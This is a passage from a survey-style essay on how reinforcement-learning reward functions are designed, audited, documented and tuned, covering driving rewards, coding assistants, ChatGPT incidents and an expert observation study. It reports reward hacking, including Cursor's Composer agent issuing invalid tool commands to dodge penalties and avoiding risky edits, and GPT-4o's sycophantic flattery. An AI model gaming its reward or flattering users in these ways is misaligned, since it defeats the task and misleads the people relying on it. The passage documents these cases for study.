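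The 24 respondents were not a random sample of practitioners. Booth and colleagues don't report how many people they invited, and those interested in reward design may have been more likely to reply. Even if the sample had been random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 74% to 98% for the use of trial and error, and from 15% to 49% for closing a loophole. I would still be surprised if trial and error were rare, but the smaller counts in the table could easily be different in another group.

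### An audit of published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues examined the rewards themselves, rather than relying on what people remember and are willing to admit, as a questionnaire does. Their audit, whose journal version appeared in 2023, covers 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. These include all 13 they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues and six from respected venues that focus on driving. They arbitrarily picked ten as "focus papers" and wrote to their authors for details that the papers left out.

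They then applied eight sanity checks. Four identify outright flaws: shaping with no guarantee of safety, a ranking of two drives that contradicts human consensus, too much tolerance of risk, and loopholes that trained agents exploit. The other four look for warning signs: missing features, features that count the same outcome twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the problem.

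Thirteen of the 19 rewards included shaping. One, for example, penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of the 13 were in focus papers, none of which separated the shaping from the rest of the reward or gave any reason to think it safe. The count involved some judgement because authors seldom label shaping, and Knox and colleagues left out two borderline cases.

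For eight focus papers, the researchers explained how they had arrived at their rewards. All had written a linear reward and then adjusted its weights or features until the agent learned a satisfactory policy. Knox and colleagues accept this practice for tuning a separate shaping reward, and also when watching the agent changes the designer's idea of what the task requires. They object to changing the definition of the problem to help one candidate solution.

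The audit found no blatant loopholes, probably because trial and error had already removed them, as Knox and colleagues suggest. An audit of published rewards can't count the earlier failures because few records of them remain. It also can't show whether another method would have produced better rewards with the same effort.

Only one of the ten focus papers fully reported its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. Missing details can lead readers to misjudge how much an agent values future rewards. In one of the other papers, the simulator calculated rewards every 0.1 seconds, but the agent chose an action, and discounting applied, only every 0.4 seconds. With γ = 0.99, a reward ten seconds away keeps 78% of its value, but a reader who assumed discounting every 0.1 seconds would calculate 37%.

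Later work suggests that rewards have not improved much. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found that driving rewards were still often poorly formulated and lacked common standards. The simplest safety term in their review is a fixed penalty for any collision, so a slow bump is penalized as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. They add that such a penalty is hard to interpret on its own. Nine of the papers they reviewed left out comfort. They drew on the earlier audit and didn't ask authors how they chose their weights, so their review supports the findings about published rewards but not those about the process of setting them.

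### From reward weights to an acceptable crash rate

Knox and colleagues' most useful check converts a reward into a crash rate that people can judge. It compares three drives: one in which the car arrives, one in which it drives well but crashes halfway, and one in which it stays parked. Nine focus papers gave enough information to estimate all three returns, including these five:

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
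|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| CARLA, 1 km drive (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway (2019) | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner (2020) | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |

Anyone would rather leave a car parked than start a drive that is certain to end in a crash, but seven of the nine rewards give the drive the higher return. In the CARLA reward, half a kilometre of progress adds 500 and the crash subtracts about 2.

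For the two rewards that rank the drives correctly, one can ask how much risk of a crash would make driving no better than staying parked. Let p be the probability of arriving at that point. Then

G(parked) = p·G(arrive) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(arrive) − G(crash))

The intersection reward, from a paper by Isele and colleagues, is −0.01 per step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, so arriving earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash after 10 steps earns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. Staying parked until the 20-second limit takes 100 steps and earns −1. Therefore

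p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 9.1/10.9 ≈ 0.835

Under this reward, driving is better than staying parked even if nearly one trip in six ends in a crash. Dividing p by 1 − p gives 5.06 successful trips per crash, and the drive that ended early adds half a trip. Each trip is about 20 metres, so the car travels 5.56 × 0.02 = 0.11 km per collision at that crash rate.

The strictest of the nine rewards has a deployment threshold of 1.02 km per collision. (Knox and colleagues print a crash return of −515.71 for this reward, but their formula gives about −2,342, which also fits their final figure.) They estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 have police-recorded collisions, and this reward would favour deploying a car that crashed 2,000 times as often.

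The same equation can be solved for the collision penalty. For the intersection reward to meet the drunk teenager's standard of about 2,000 km per collision, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 10 to about 180,000.

One objection is that an agent facing such a penalty may correctly learn that it drives too badly to set off, and so never practise. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a policy that already drives well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves.

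The estimates also depend heavily on assumptions. They ignore discounting, although most of the papers used it in training, and Knox and colleagues had to guess some path lengths. The estimates also change with the time limit. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds when the view was blocked, and with that limit staying parked earns −3, p falls to 0.65 and the distance per collision falls to 47 metres. The comparison with human drivers is unfair in one respect, because a simulator counts a light bump as a collision, but drivers may never report one to the police. Still, a gap of three orders of magnitude is large enough to remain despite such errors.

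Arriving earns more than crashing under all nine rewards, so a well-trained agent still avoids a crash when it can drive on, and the indifference point does not predict how often the trained car will crash. The risk arises when the alternative to crashing is waiting. The roundabout reward subtracts 0.1 every 0.1 seconds and 10 for a collision, so after ten seconds behind an obstacle the car has lost as much as the collision penalty. Abouelazm and colleagues use the same kind of case to explain why an agent might drive into a stationary obstacle.

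### Choosing and changing rewards in deployed systems

Companies that train AI models on feedback from customers have also begun to describe their rewards, including one that starts from a chosen threshold. Cursor is a code editor whose Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, suppose that the model should show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. They assign 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 to showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion has an expected reward of

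0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive exactly when p is above 0.25. The reward they actually use is more complicated, since it also takes account of the length of a suggestion. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The method works neatly here because one decision has two outcomes. A driving reward with five features has no single threshold from which to work.

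GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that an early version of its code-completion model learned to write long completions full of comments, so the team added a penalty for unnecessary comments. GitHub had also found that focusing heavily on acceptance rate could favour short, simple suggestions, and it began to optimise for how much of the accepted code users kept.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learned to avoid penalties in two ways. The team originally discarded any training example in which the agent issued an invalid command to a tool, such as a file reader. The agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward. The team fixed this by counting those examples as failures. The agent also learned to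 ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The team noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward. The invalid commands resulted from the choice of which runs received a reward, not from a wrong weight, so a designer who checked only the reward formula would not have found the problem.

### The GPT-4o update and the goblins

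The best-known case involves GPT-4o, then a main model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. An update in late April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It then published a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

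OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. Staff choose the signals and their weights. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a new term can do this even if the old weights stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the main signal has a weight of 1, the flattering answer earns the higher total reward once the weight on the ratings exceeds 0.4.

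The update passed its standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because the users had responded well. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. The expert testers had noticed a problem by watching the model that the metrics had missed. Most practitioners in the survey also judged rewards by watching the agent.

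The account is at best suggestive evidence about reward weights. OpenAI published no weights and called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI reports no experiment that removed only the ratings signal.

A later case rests on better evidence. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets investigators checked, the Nerdy reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problems without those words.

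The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was on, yet during training the creatures became more common by nearly the same proportion when it was off. In the theory of the previous section, an agent can act differently in every state, so a reward given in some states need not affect behaviour in unrelated ones. But a neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so behaviour rewarded in some states can spread to others. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so staff had to add an instruction to suppress the goblins in its coding tool.

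These companies chose which failures to publish and described them after finding a remedy. The cases show that people who run large deployed systems revise rewards after seeing bad behaviour, much as researchers do with gridworlds. They don't show how often this happens or how many bad rewards go unnoticed.

### Reward reports

Much of the uncertainty in this evidence comes from missing records. Knox and colleagues ask researchers to publish the full problem specification and the reasons for it, partly because writing these down may expose mistakes. They suspect that papers with incomplete descriptions also have worse rewards, but they haven't tested this.

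In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) propose a "reward report" for deployed systems. They argue that many of the risks of reinforcement learning arise when designers specify the task, so regulators need to see those choices as well as the system's outputs. The report would let outsiders audit the choices and challenge them in court.

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a template with six sections, covering the system's basic details, goals, affected people, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. Several questions address gaps that the driving audit revealed. Designers must explain how they scaled the reward terms against one another and list any metrics they used for tuning but left out of the reward. They must also describe known cases of reward hacking in the same field and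 any implementation tricks that had a surprisingly large effect.

The main difference from existing documentation is a changelog, in which designers record each update and what prompted it. Designers also name events that should trigger a review, such as a safety metric crossing a set limit. For the GPT-4o update, a changelog would have recorded the new ratings signal and why OpenAI added it. A review trigger for sycophancy would have required OpenAI to measure sycophancy, which its launch process did not include.

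Gilbert and colleagues completed example reports for several systems, including one for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 based on public documents and correspondence with its designers. They didn't test whether keeping a report leads to better rewards. Companies may also be unwilling to publish their reward weights, and a designer can accurately record a badly chosen weight. The changelog would still rely on designers' own accounts, but they would write it at the time of each change, whereas the survey asked people to recall work from up to a year earlier.

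## Simulations of the same reward under different learners

A designer judges a reward function by the agent it produces with one learner. If a revised reward produces a better agent, it may describe the task better, or it may just suit that learner. To find out which, Booth and colleagues ran simulations of Hungry Thirsty that tested each reward with different learners.

### What counts as overfitting

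A statistical model overfits when it does well on the data used to fit it and poorly on new data. Booth and colleagues apply the idea to rewards, with learners in place of data. Write M(r, D) for the average task metric of agents that the learners in a set D train on reward r. A reward r₁ is overfit to a few learners D₁, taken from a wider set D, if there is another reward r₂ for which

M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁)

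M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

Some of their results show how this works. Each score below is the number of steps on which an agent was fed, added up over 2,000 training episodes of 200 steps and averaged over 1,000 agents. (The scores are midpoints of the ranges that Booth and colleagues report.)

| Reward function | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] | 99,100 | 9,900 | 54,500 |
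| [−1, −1, 0, 1] | 60,100 | 98,700 | 79,400 |
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 98,100 | 100,700 | 99,400 |

If D contains only these two learners, [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] is overfit to γ = 0.99. It beats [−1, −1, 0, 1] by 39,000 there but trails it by about 25,000 on average. The reward in the bottom row does well with both learners. It is the task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], multiplied by 0.55 and reduced by 0.05, and neither change affects the ranking of policies.

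The definition does not specify which learners belong in D. Someone who will use only one learner loses nothing by tuning the reward to it. Tuning becomes a problem when people reuse the reward with other learners, especially to compare algorithms. Booth and colleagues give the example of a researcher who removes one component of an algorithm to see whether that component helps. If the designer tuned the reward with the component in place, a drop in performance may only mean that the reward does not suit the changed algorithm.

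### Ranking rewards under different learners

To find out how common the problem is, Booth and colleagues trained ten agents on each of 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. They repeated this with three discount factors and two learning rates. The score again counts fed steps throughout training, so a reward scores worse if agents take longer to learn good behaviour from it.

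They then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. For every pair of rewards, one checks whether two learners put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Booth and colleagues used a version that corrects for ties. The rankings from learners with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a τ of 0.07. If ties are ignored, the two learners ordered about 53.5% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% expected by chance.

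Training neural networks on thousands of rewards would have taken too long, so the comparison of algorithms used 107 rewards that experts had written in a separate study. All were valid in the easier layouts. The algorithms were Q-learning and three that use neural networks: DDQN, which learns action values as Q-learning does, and PPO and A2C, which adjust the policy directly.

| Learners compared | Rewards | τ |
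|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

With only 107 rewards, unrelated rankings can easily give values of up to about 0.13 in either direction, so only the PPO and A2C rankings clearly agree more than chance would predict. Even these two would order more than a third of the pairs of rewards differently. The plain task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], was the best reward for both PPO and A2C, but no other pair of algorithms had the same best reward.

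### A reward that works with DDQN and fails with A2C

The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] scored 232,055 with DDQN, or about 46 fed steps per episode. With A2C it scored 107, or about one fed step every 47 episodes. Picking the most extreme gap from many comparisons favours lucky results, so Booth and colleagues trained 30 more agents with each algorithm. The gap shrank but remained large, with scores of about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C.

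They don't explain the difference. One possibility is that A2C agents find the water first and stay there, since this reward pays 0.2 for every step spent hungry but not thirsty. A designer using A2C would see an agent that hardly ever eats and would probably lower the 0.2. A designer using DDQN would see an agent that eats fairly often and might leave it alone. Both choices would be sensible, but they'd produce different rewards for the same task.

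Anyone who watches one learner and revises the reward is therefore partly tuning the reward to that learner. Better pictures of the agent don't solve this, because a video, a learning curve and a heatmap all show the combined effect of the reward and the learner. (Whether human designers overfit in practice is a question for the observation study in the next section.)

### Noise and low discount factors

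The correlations probably overstate the disagreement between learners. If many rewards perform about equally well, ten agents per reward are too few to rank them, and two batches of agents from the same learner would also disagree. Booth and colleagues do not report how much such batches disagree. Their own results also look noisy. The reward that ranked first at γ = 0.8 after ten runs, [−0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.5], scored only 87,700 over 1,000 runs, while the winner from γ = 0.99 scored 107,300 at the same setting.

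Noise can't explain all the differences, though. In 16 of 18 such reruns, the best reward for a setting significantly beat a top reward from another setting. All the largest gaps retested with Q-learning also held up over 1,000 runs.

Low discount factors raise a different problem, because they can change the task itself. Take [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] at γ = 0.5 on the 6 × 6 grid, where food and water are at least five steps apart. A thirsty agent that never drinks again loses 0.05 per step, for a discounted total of 0.05/(1 − 0.5) = 0.1. To eat, it must first drink and then walk at least five steps at −0.1 each, which costs

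0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.0125 + 0.00625 ≈ 0.194

Even if the agent then received the maximum reward of 1 on every step forever, that would be worth only 2/32 ≈ 0.063 from five steps away. The trip would still be worth about −0.131, which is worse than staying thirsty. The best policy is therefore never to drink, and a perfect learner would fail at the task too. The score of 9,900 mostly reflects a reward that is invalid at γ = 0.5, so it is weak evidence of how well Q-learning copes with this reward.

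*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of inference methods, a reward inferred from behaviour under one discount factor is not guaranteed to produce the right policy under another, even if the two discount factors are close.

This objection doesn't apply to the learning rate, which has no effect on which policy is best. Yet τ was only 0.11 when the learning rate varied. The comparison of algorithms also kept γ at 0.99. But Booth and colleagues gave each algorithm a single fixed configuration, so some of the failures may come from settings that didn't suit the algorithm. They also chose the variations deliberately, with one learning rate five times the other, and a designer who makes small adjustments may see less disruption.

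### Evidence beyond the gridworld

The evidence so far comes from one small environment, but there is also evidence from others. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents to land a simulated spacecraft. They varied one reward weight and one learner setting at a time over a grid of 10,000 combinations, with ten runs per combination. The best weight on distance to the landing pad shifted a lot as the learner's settings changed. The best weight on velocity shifted less, and the best weight on tilting hardly shifted at all. Some weights gave poor results under every setting, so a designer could discover this with any of those learners.

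They then let a search program tune the reward weights, the learner's settings or both. These are the median scores:

| Task and algorithm | Default | Weights tuned | Learner tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid walking, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Four-legged walking, PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Wiping a table, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |

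For the humanoid with PPO, tuning the reward weights and the learner together gained 1,237, more than the sum of the gains from tuning each alone (268 and 630). One would expect this if the best weights depend on the learner. With SAC, another neural-network algorithm, the combined gain was smaller than the sum, and for the four-legged robot, tuning the learner alone did as well as tuning both. So the dependence also exists outside Hungry Thirsty, but its size varies by task and by weight.

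A reward can even be overfit to the luck of particular runs. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) used two search methods to find rewards for PPO agents in gridworlds, scoring each reward on three runs per task. The three best rewards from the more sophisticated method scored 0.68 to 0.71 during the search but only 0.50 to 0.60 when the same learner was given ten fresh runs per task. Oddly, the three best from random search improved when retested. A person who trains one agent per reward has even less protection against luck than a search with three runs.

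On the other side, Metoyer cites work by Zheng and colleagues in which rewards learned over many agents' lifetimes also helped other kinds of agents. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that rewards recovered from demonstrations with PPO worked nearly as well as the true reward when SAC trained new agents on them. Rewards recovered with SAC did poorly whether PPO or SAC trained the new agents.

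The choice of learner also affects how much the reward seems to matter. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses PPO with a modest training budget on its robot-arm tasks because a stronger learner solves several of them under almost any reasonable reward. A designer with a strong learner may therefore find it easy to write a reward that fails with a weaker one.

### Defining the reward twice

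Booth and colleagues recommend defining one reward function to specify the task and another to aid training, with the designer tuning the second along with the learning rate and other settings. The task reward stays the same when the learner changes, so researchers can compare algorithms fairly even if each one trains on a different reward. Dierkes and colleagues make the same separation, and their search program scores every policy by the task objective alone.

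I think this is good advice, but it reduces the harm from overfitting without preventing it. It also requires a task reward that somebody can write down. Hungry Thirsty has an obvious one, but Booth and colleagues acknowledge that specifying the metric is often difficult in itself. A designer who can only judge success by whether the behaviour looks right has nothing fixed to compare the training reward with.

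### Changing the reward while training continues

So far, each agent has learned from scratch under a single reward. A designer who lacks the resources to train a new agent each time may change a reward weight and let the same agent continue learning, but the agent will still hold estimates it formed under the old reward.

Suppose a Q-learning agent has learned to stay at the water with b = 0.3 and γ = 0.99. In an endless run, staying is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.99) = 30. If the designer lowers b to −0.5, the correct value becomes −50. Each update changes the estimate Q to

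Q + α(−0.5 + γQ − Q)

where α is the learning rate. Because the old estimate is part of its own target, the error shrinks only by a factor of 1 − α(1 − γ), which is 0.9995 at α = 0.05. The estimate takes about 940 updates to fall below zero, or nearly five episodes spent entirely at the water. The agent may leave earlier, but until the estimates settle it is comparing numbers that mix two rewards. A designer who watches only the first few episodes could easily conclude that the new weight has no effect.

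Stored experience causes a similar problem. Off-policy algorithms such as DDQN and SAC keep learning from past steps saved in a replay buffer, including the rewards the agent received at the time. *PEBBLE* (2021), a method that updates its reward from human feedback during training, recalculates the reward of every stored step after each update. This made learning more stable and greatly improved performance. It works because the old states and actions still accurately record how the environment behaves, and only the reward labels are out of date.

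But relabelling can't add experience the agent never had. If the old agent stayed at the water, the buffer contains little about the food, whichever reward is used to relabel it. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested how much old experience helps in a racing game by training two agents for each of five reward functions, one with the replay buffer from the previous round of reward design and one without it. The old buffer could help considerably early in training, but both agents ended up behaving similarly.

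Relabelling is also riskier when one agent has to serve many weightings. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a technique that relabels past steps with substitute weights. The technique was designed for swapping goals, and it is central to the results that swapping weights, unlike swapping goals, changes the definition of the reward.

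### Keeping the old policy or starting again

A designer can also start training on the next reward from the already trained policy, which is called a warm start. The agent can already move, so it skips the slowest part of training. But Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, warn that if the new reward is very different, a copied policy may learn slowly or not at all. A fully trained network can also lose its ability to adapt, and then training it further takes longer than starting from scratch.

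Their solution is to blend the old network's parameters with random ones:

θ_start = kθ_old + (1 − k)θ_random

At k = 1 this is an ordinary warm start, and at k = 0 it is training from scratch. Short training trials determine k for each new reward. Huang and colleagues report an average normalised improvement of 95.3% on robot tasks while using 89% of the data. Their method also changes how a language model searches for rewards, so the figure doesn't isolate the benefit of blending.

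A more direct test gives weaker support for starting from the best earlier policy (a warm start). *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured the effect of 30 design choices across nine tasks, with five runs per condition. Only four clearly helped, and warm starts were not among them. The benchmark's two strongest methods do use warm starts, but they inherited the feature from an older method.

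Keeping only some parts of the learner may be better. *LACE-CRAFT* (2026), a system that redesigns a robot's body and reward together, keeps the policy network and the statistics that scale its inputs, and resets the rest. New value estimates then need data before they can guide the policy. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that agents learning corrections to an existing policy need warm-up data first. Data from the existing policy works well for this, and adding random exploration doesn't improve the results.

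Warm starts also make a reward harder to judge. If an agent succeeds after training on five rewards in turn, the success is due to the whole sequence, and a new agent trained only on the final reward may fail. Huang and colleagues accept this because they want rewards that suit the current policy rather than universal ones. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) likewise lets a teacher redesign the training reward each round to suit the learner at that stage, but keeps the original reward separate from the training reward.

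A planned change can be useful for the same reason. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a small language model on programming puzzles, first giving it credit for each test its program passed. After 100 training steps, the researchers switched to a reward only for passing every test. The model improved faster and more steadily than one trained on the all-or-nothing reward from the start, which sometimes got worse again. The evidence is a single pair of training curves, but the order of the rewards makes sense because partial credit helps the agent early on and training finishes on the reward that defines the task.

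## An observation study of experts working with a visitation heatmap

The simulations show that a reward can suit one learner and fail with another, but they don't show how people write such rewards. To find out, Booth and colleagues watched 30 people each spend an hour on Hungry Thirsty, thinking aloud while an experimenter took notes. Every participant had a live visitation heatmap on the screen. The study reveals a good deal about how experts choose reward weights but very little about the heatmap.

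### An hour with a notebook

The participants came from four US research universities. To count as experts, they had to have done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a class that covered it in depth. One was a postdoctoral researcher, 17 were PhD students, five were master's students and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each received $40.

Participants worked in a Jupyter notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code. They had to choose the four rewards, a learning algorithm and its settings, including the discount factor. The notebook presented the reward and algorithm choices in random order, to avoid pushing participants towards trial and error with the reward. They had to train at least three agents, but the experimenter told them they could train the same one three times.

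After 55 minutes, the experts submitted their best combination of reward, algorithm and settings, then answered five questions about their approach. The researchers promised to train a new agent on each submission and to pay another $10 to the people who submitted the ten best.

Participants had limited time for training runs. On the researchers' machine, a full run with standard settings took about 3 minutes with DDQN, 7 with PPO and 8.5 with A2C. At that speed, someone who chose A2C could finish at most six full runs, even with no pauses between them, though participants could stop a run early. The first 12 participants struggled on the 6 × 6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 the 4 × 4 grid.

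### What the heatmap counted

Beside the heatmap, the notebook plotted live curves of the fed steps and the undiscounted return in each episode. Booth and colleagues say only that the heatmap shows where the agent spends its time, and don't give the period over which it counted visits.

How a designer should read the map depends on the period it covers. A standard run with one of the neural-network algorithms has 5,000 episodes of 200 steps each. Suppose an agent stays at the water for the first 4,000 episodes and then learns to fetch food. If the map adds up every visit since the start, 80% of its shading at the end of training comes from the old behaviour. A map of the last hundred episodes would show only the new behaviour. A designer looking at the first map could easily change a reward that had just begun to work.

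Such changes do occur. *HASARD* (2025), a set of test environments for agents that must act safely based on images, includes heatmaps that show an agent favouring different parts of the map at different stages of training.

Maps of different agents are also hard to compare in Hungry Thirsty, because food and water move to new corners for each agent. A dark bottom-left corner may mean drinking for one agent and eating for the next.

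### How many rewards were valid

To judge the submitted rewards without the noise of training, Booth and colleagues used value iteration. This method calculates a nearly optimal policy directly from the rules of the environment, by updating the value of every state again and again until the values settle. For a given placement of food and water, the test works as follows:

1. Calculate the best policy for the sparse reward, [0, 0, 1, 1], with γ = 0.99.
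2. Calculate the best policy for the expert's reward, with the expert's own γ.
3. Run both policies for 100 episodes with the same random seed and compare the average number of fed steps.
4. If the two averages are equal, the reward is valid for that placement.

A reward encodes the task if it is valid for all 12 placements. No agent has to learn anything, so the learning algorithm can't cause a failure, though the cause may be a low discount factor rather than the four rewards.

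| Valid rewards | 6 × 6 grid | 4 × 4 grid | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and water in adjacent corners | 10 of 12 | 15 of 18 | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| Food and water in opposite corners | 4 of 12 | 10 of 18 | 14 of 30 (47%) |

The 47% combines two tests of different difficulty, because opposite corners are further apart on the large grid. In the worked case from the theory section, the agent leaves the water only if b, the reward for being hungry but not thirsty, is below about 0.05 on the small grid (nine steps) and below −0.23 on the large grid (16 steps). But with so few people on each grid, the difference between 4 of 12 and 10 of 18 could easily be chance.

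At least 11 experts, then, submitted a reward that works in the easy layouts and fails in the hardest ones. They could easily have missed this in the plots. Only four of the 12 placements put food and water in opposite corners, so an expert who trained three agents had a 30% chance of never seeing one. All three plots would then have looked fine, because each shows one agent in one layout. The expert needed to try the reward in another layout, and a more detailed heatmap wouldn't have helped. Booth and colleagues therefore stress the value of tools that search for environments where a reward fails.

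Five rewards failed even with food and water in adjacent corners. The plots should have helped here, because a fully trained agent that never eats keeps the curve of fed steps near zero. But an agent that hasn't finished learning may still eat occasionally, which makes a bad reward look partly right. Booth and colleagues don't report what these five people saw on their screens.

### Scoring states instead of adding up rewards

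When asked to choose four numbers, 25 of the 30 experts (83%) described ranking the four conditions from best to worst and spacing the numbers to match. Participant P25 gave the top reward of 1 to being fed and not thirsty and −1 to being hungry and thirsty, and reasoned that "Being ¬T is better than being ¬H" (¬T means not thirsty and ¬H means not hungry). The resulting reward was [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. Booth and colleagues found that the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely.

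The simplified round trip from the theory section, with the food D steps away and ten meals per trip, shows why. One refinement is needed, because the tenth meal leaves the agent fed but thirsty and so earns c instead of d. Over the 10 + 2D steps of a trip, the totals are

staying: b(10 + 2D)

round trip: Db + 9d + c + Da

With the food nine steps away, the submitted rewards compare like this:

| Reward | Staying at the water | Round trip |
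|---|---|---|
| Task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 10 |
| P25, [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] | 8.4 | 2.35 |
| P23, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] | 14 | 13.55 |
| P20, [−5, 15, 5, 100] | 420 | 995 |

Under P25's reward, the agent gets more reward by staying put than by going to the food when the food is more than about four steps away. A good meal gives a reward of 1, but the agent can collect 0.3 on every step without moving.

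P25's ranking makes sense as a judgement of how promising each condition is. A hungry agent that isn't thirsty can go and eat, while a fed but thirsty one has to return to the water before it can eat again. But the learner already accounts for an agent's prospects by adding up future rewards. A reward for good prospects counts them again on every step, even when the agent does nothing with them. Numbers like P25's would have been harmless as potentials in potential-based shaping, but the notebook's four numbers can't express that kind of shaping.

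Nine of the 30 experts mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. P5, for example, realised that a large penalty for being hungry and thirsty would also apply all the way back to the water. Since 25 experts ranked the states, at least four must have both ranked them and talked about accumulation.

Participant P23 correctly warned against a positive reward for being hungry and not thirsty, because the agent would "accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". Yet P23 submitted the reward from the theory section that gives 0.5 for that condition and fails in the opposite-corners layout. Booth and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. P23 may have run out of time, or may have seen agents doing well in easier layouts, where the reward is valid. Either way, understanding accumulation in principle wasn't enough, because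 the two totals in the table differ by less than half a point over 28 steps, which nobody could judge by eye.

### Whether state scoring caused the invalid rewards

Booth and colleagues conclude from what participants said that neglect of accumulation was the main cause of invalid rewards. Cases such as P25's make this plausible, but the researchers don't report how often state scorers and other participants wrote valid rewards. Only five people did not score states, so at least nine of the 14 fully valid rewards came from people who did. Some participants may also have considered accumulation without mentioning it while thinking aloud.

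The format of the task may have encouraged the habit. The experts had to give a number for each of the four conditions listed in the notebook, which resembles grading. Designers who write a reward for a robot usually choose the features as well, and may think about them differently. But people who reward agents live show a similar short-sightedness (see the next section), so the notebook is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

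A later experiment with non-experts suggests that state scoring causes fewer problems in some tasks. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) showed 15 people videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, participants wrote a reward function that should produce the same behaviour and, separately, a list of goals, meaning facts that should be true at the end. They got 21 of the 45 reward functions right, but only eight of the 45 goal lists. Many had listed facts that were true halfway through but not at the end, such as the robot holding the suitcase. Five new participants, whose videos highlighted facts that stopped being true, got 10 of 15 reward functions and 11 of 15 goal lists right.

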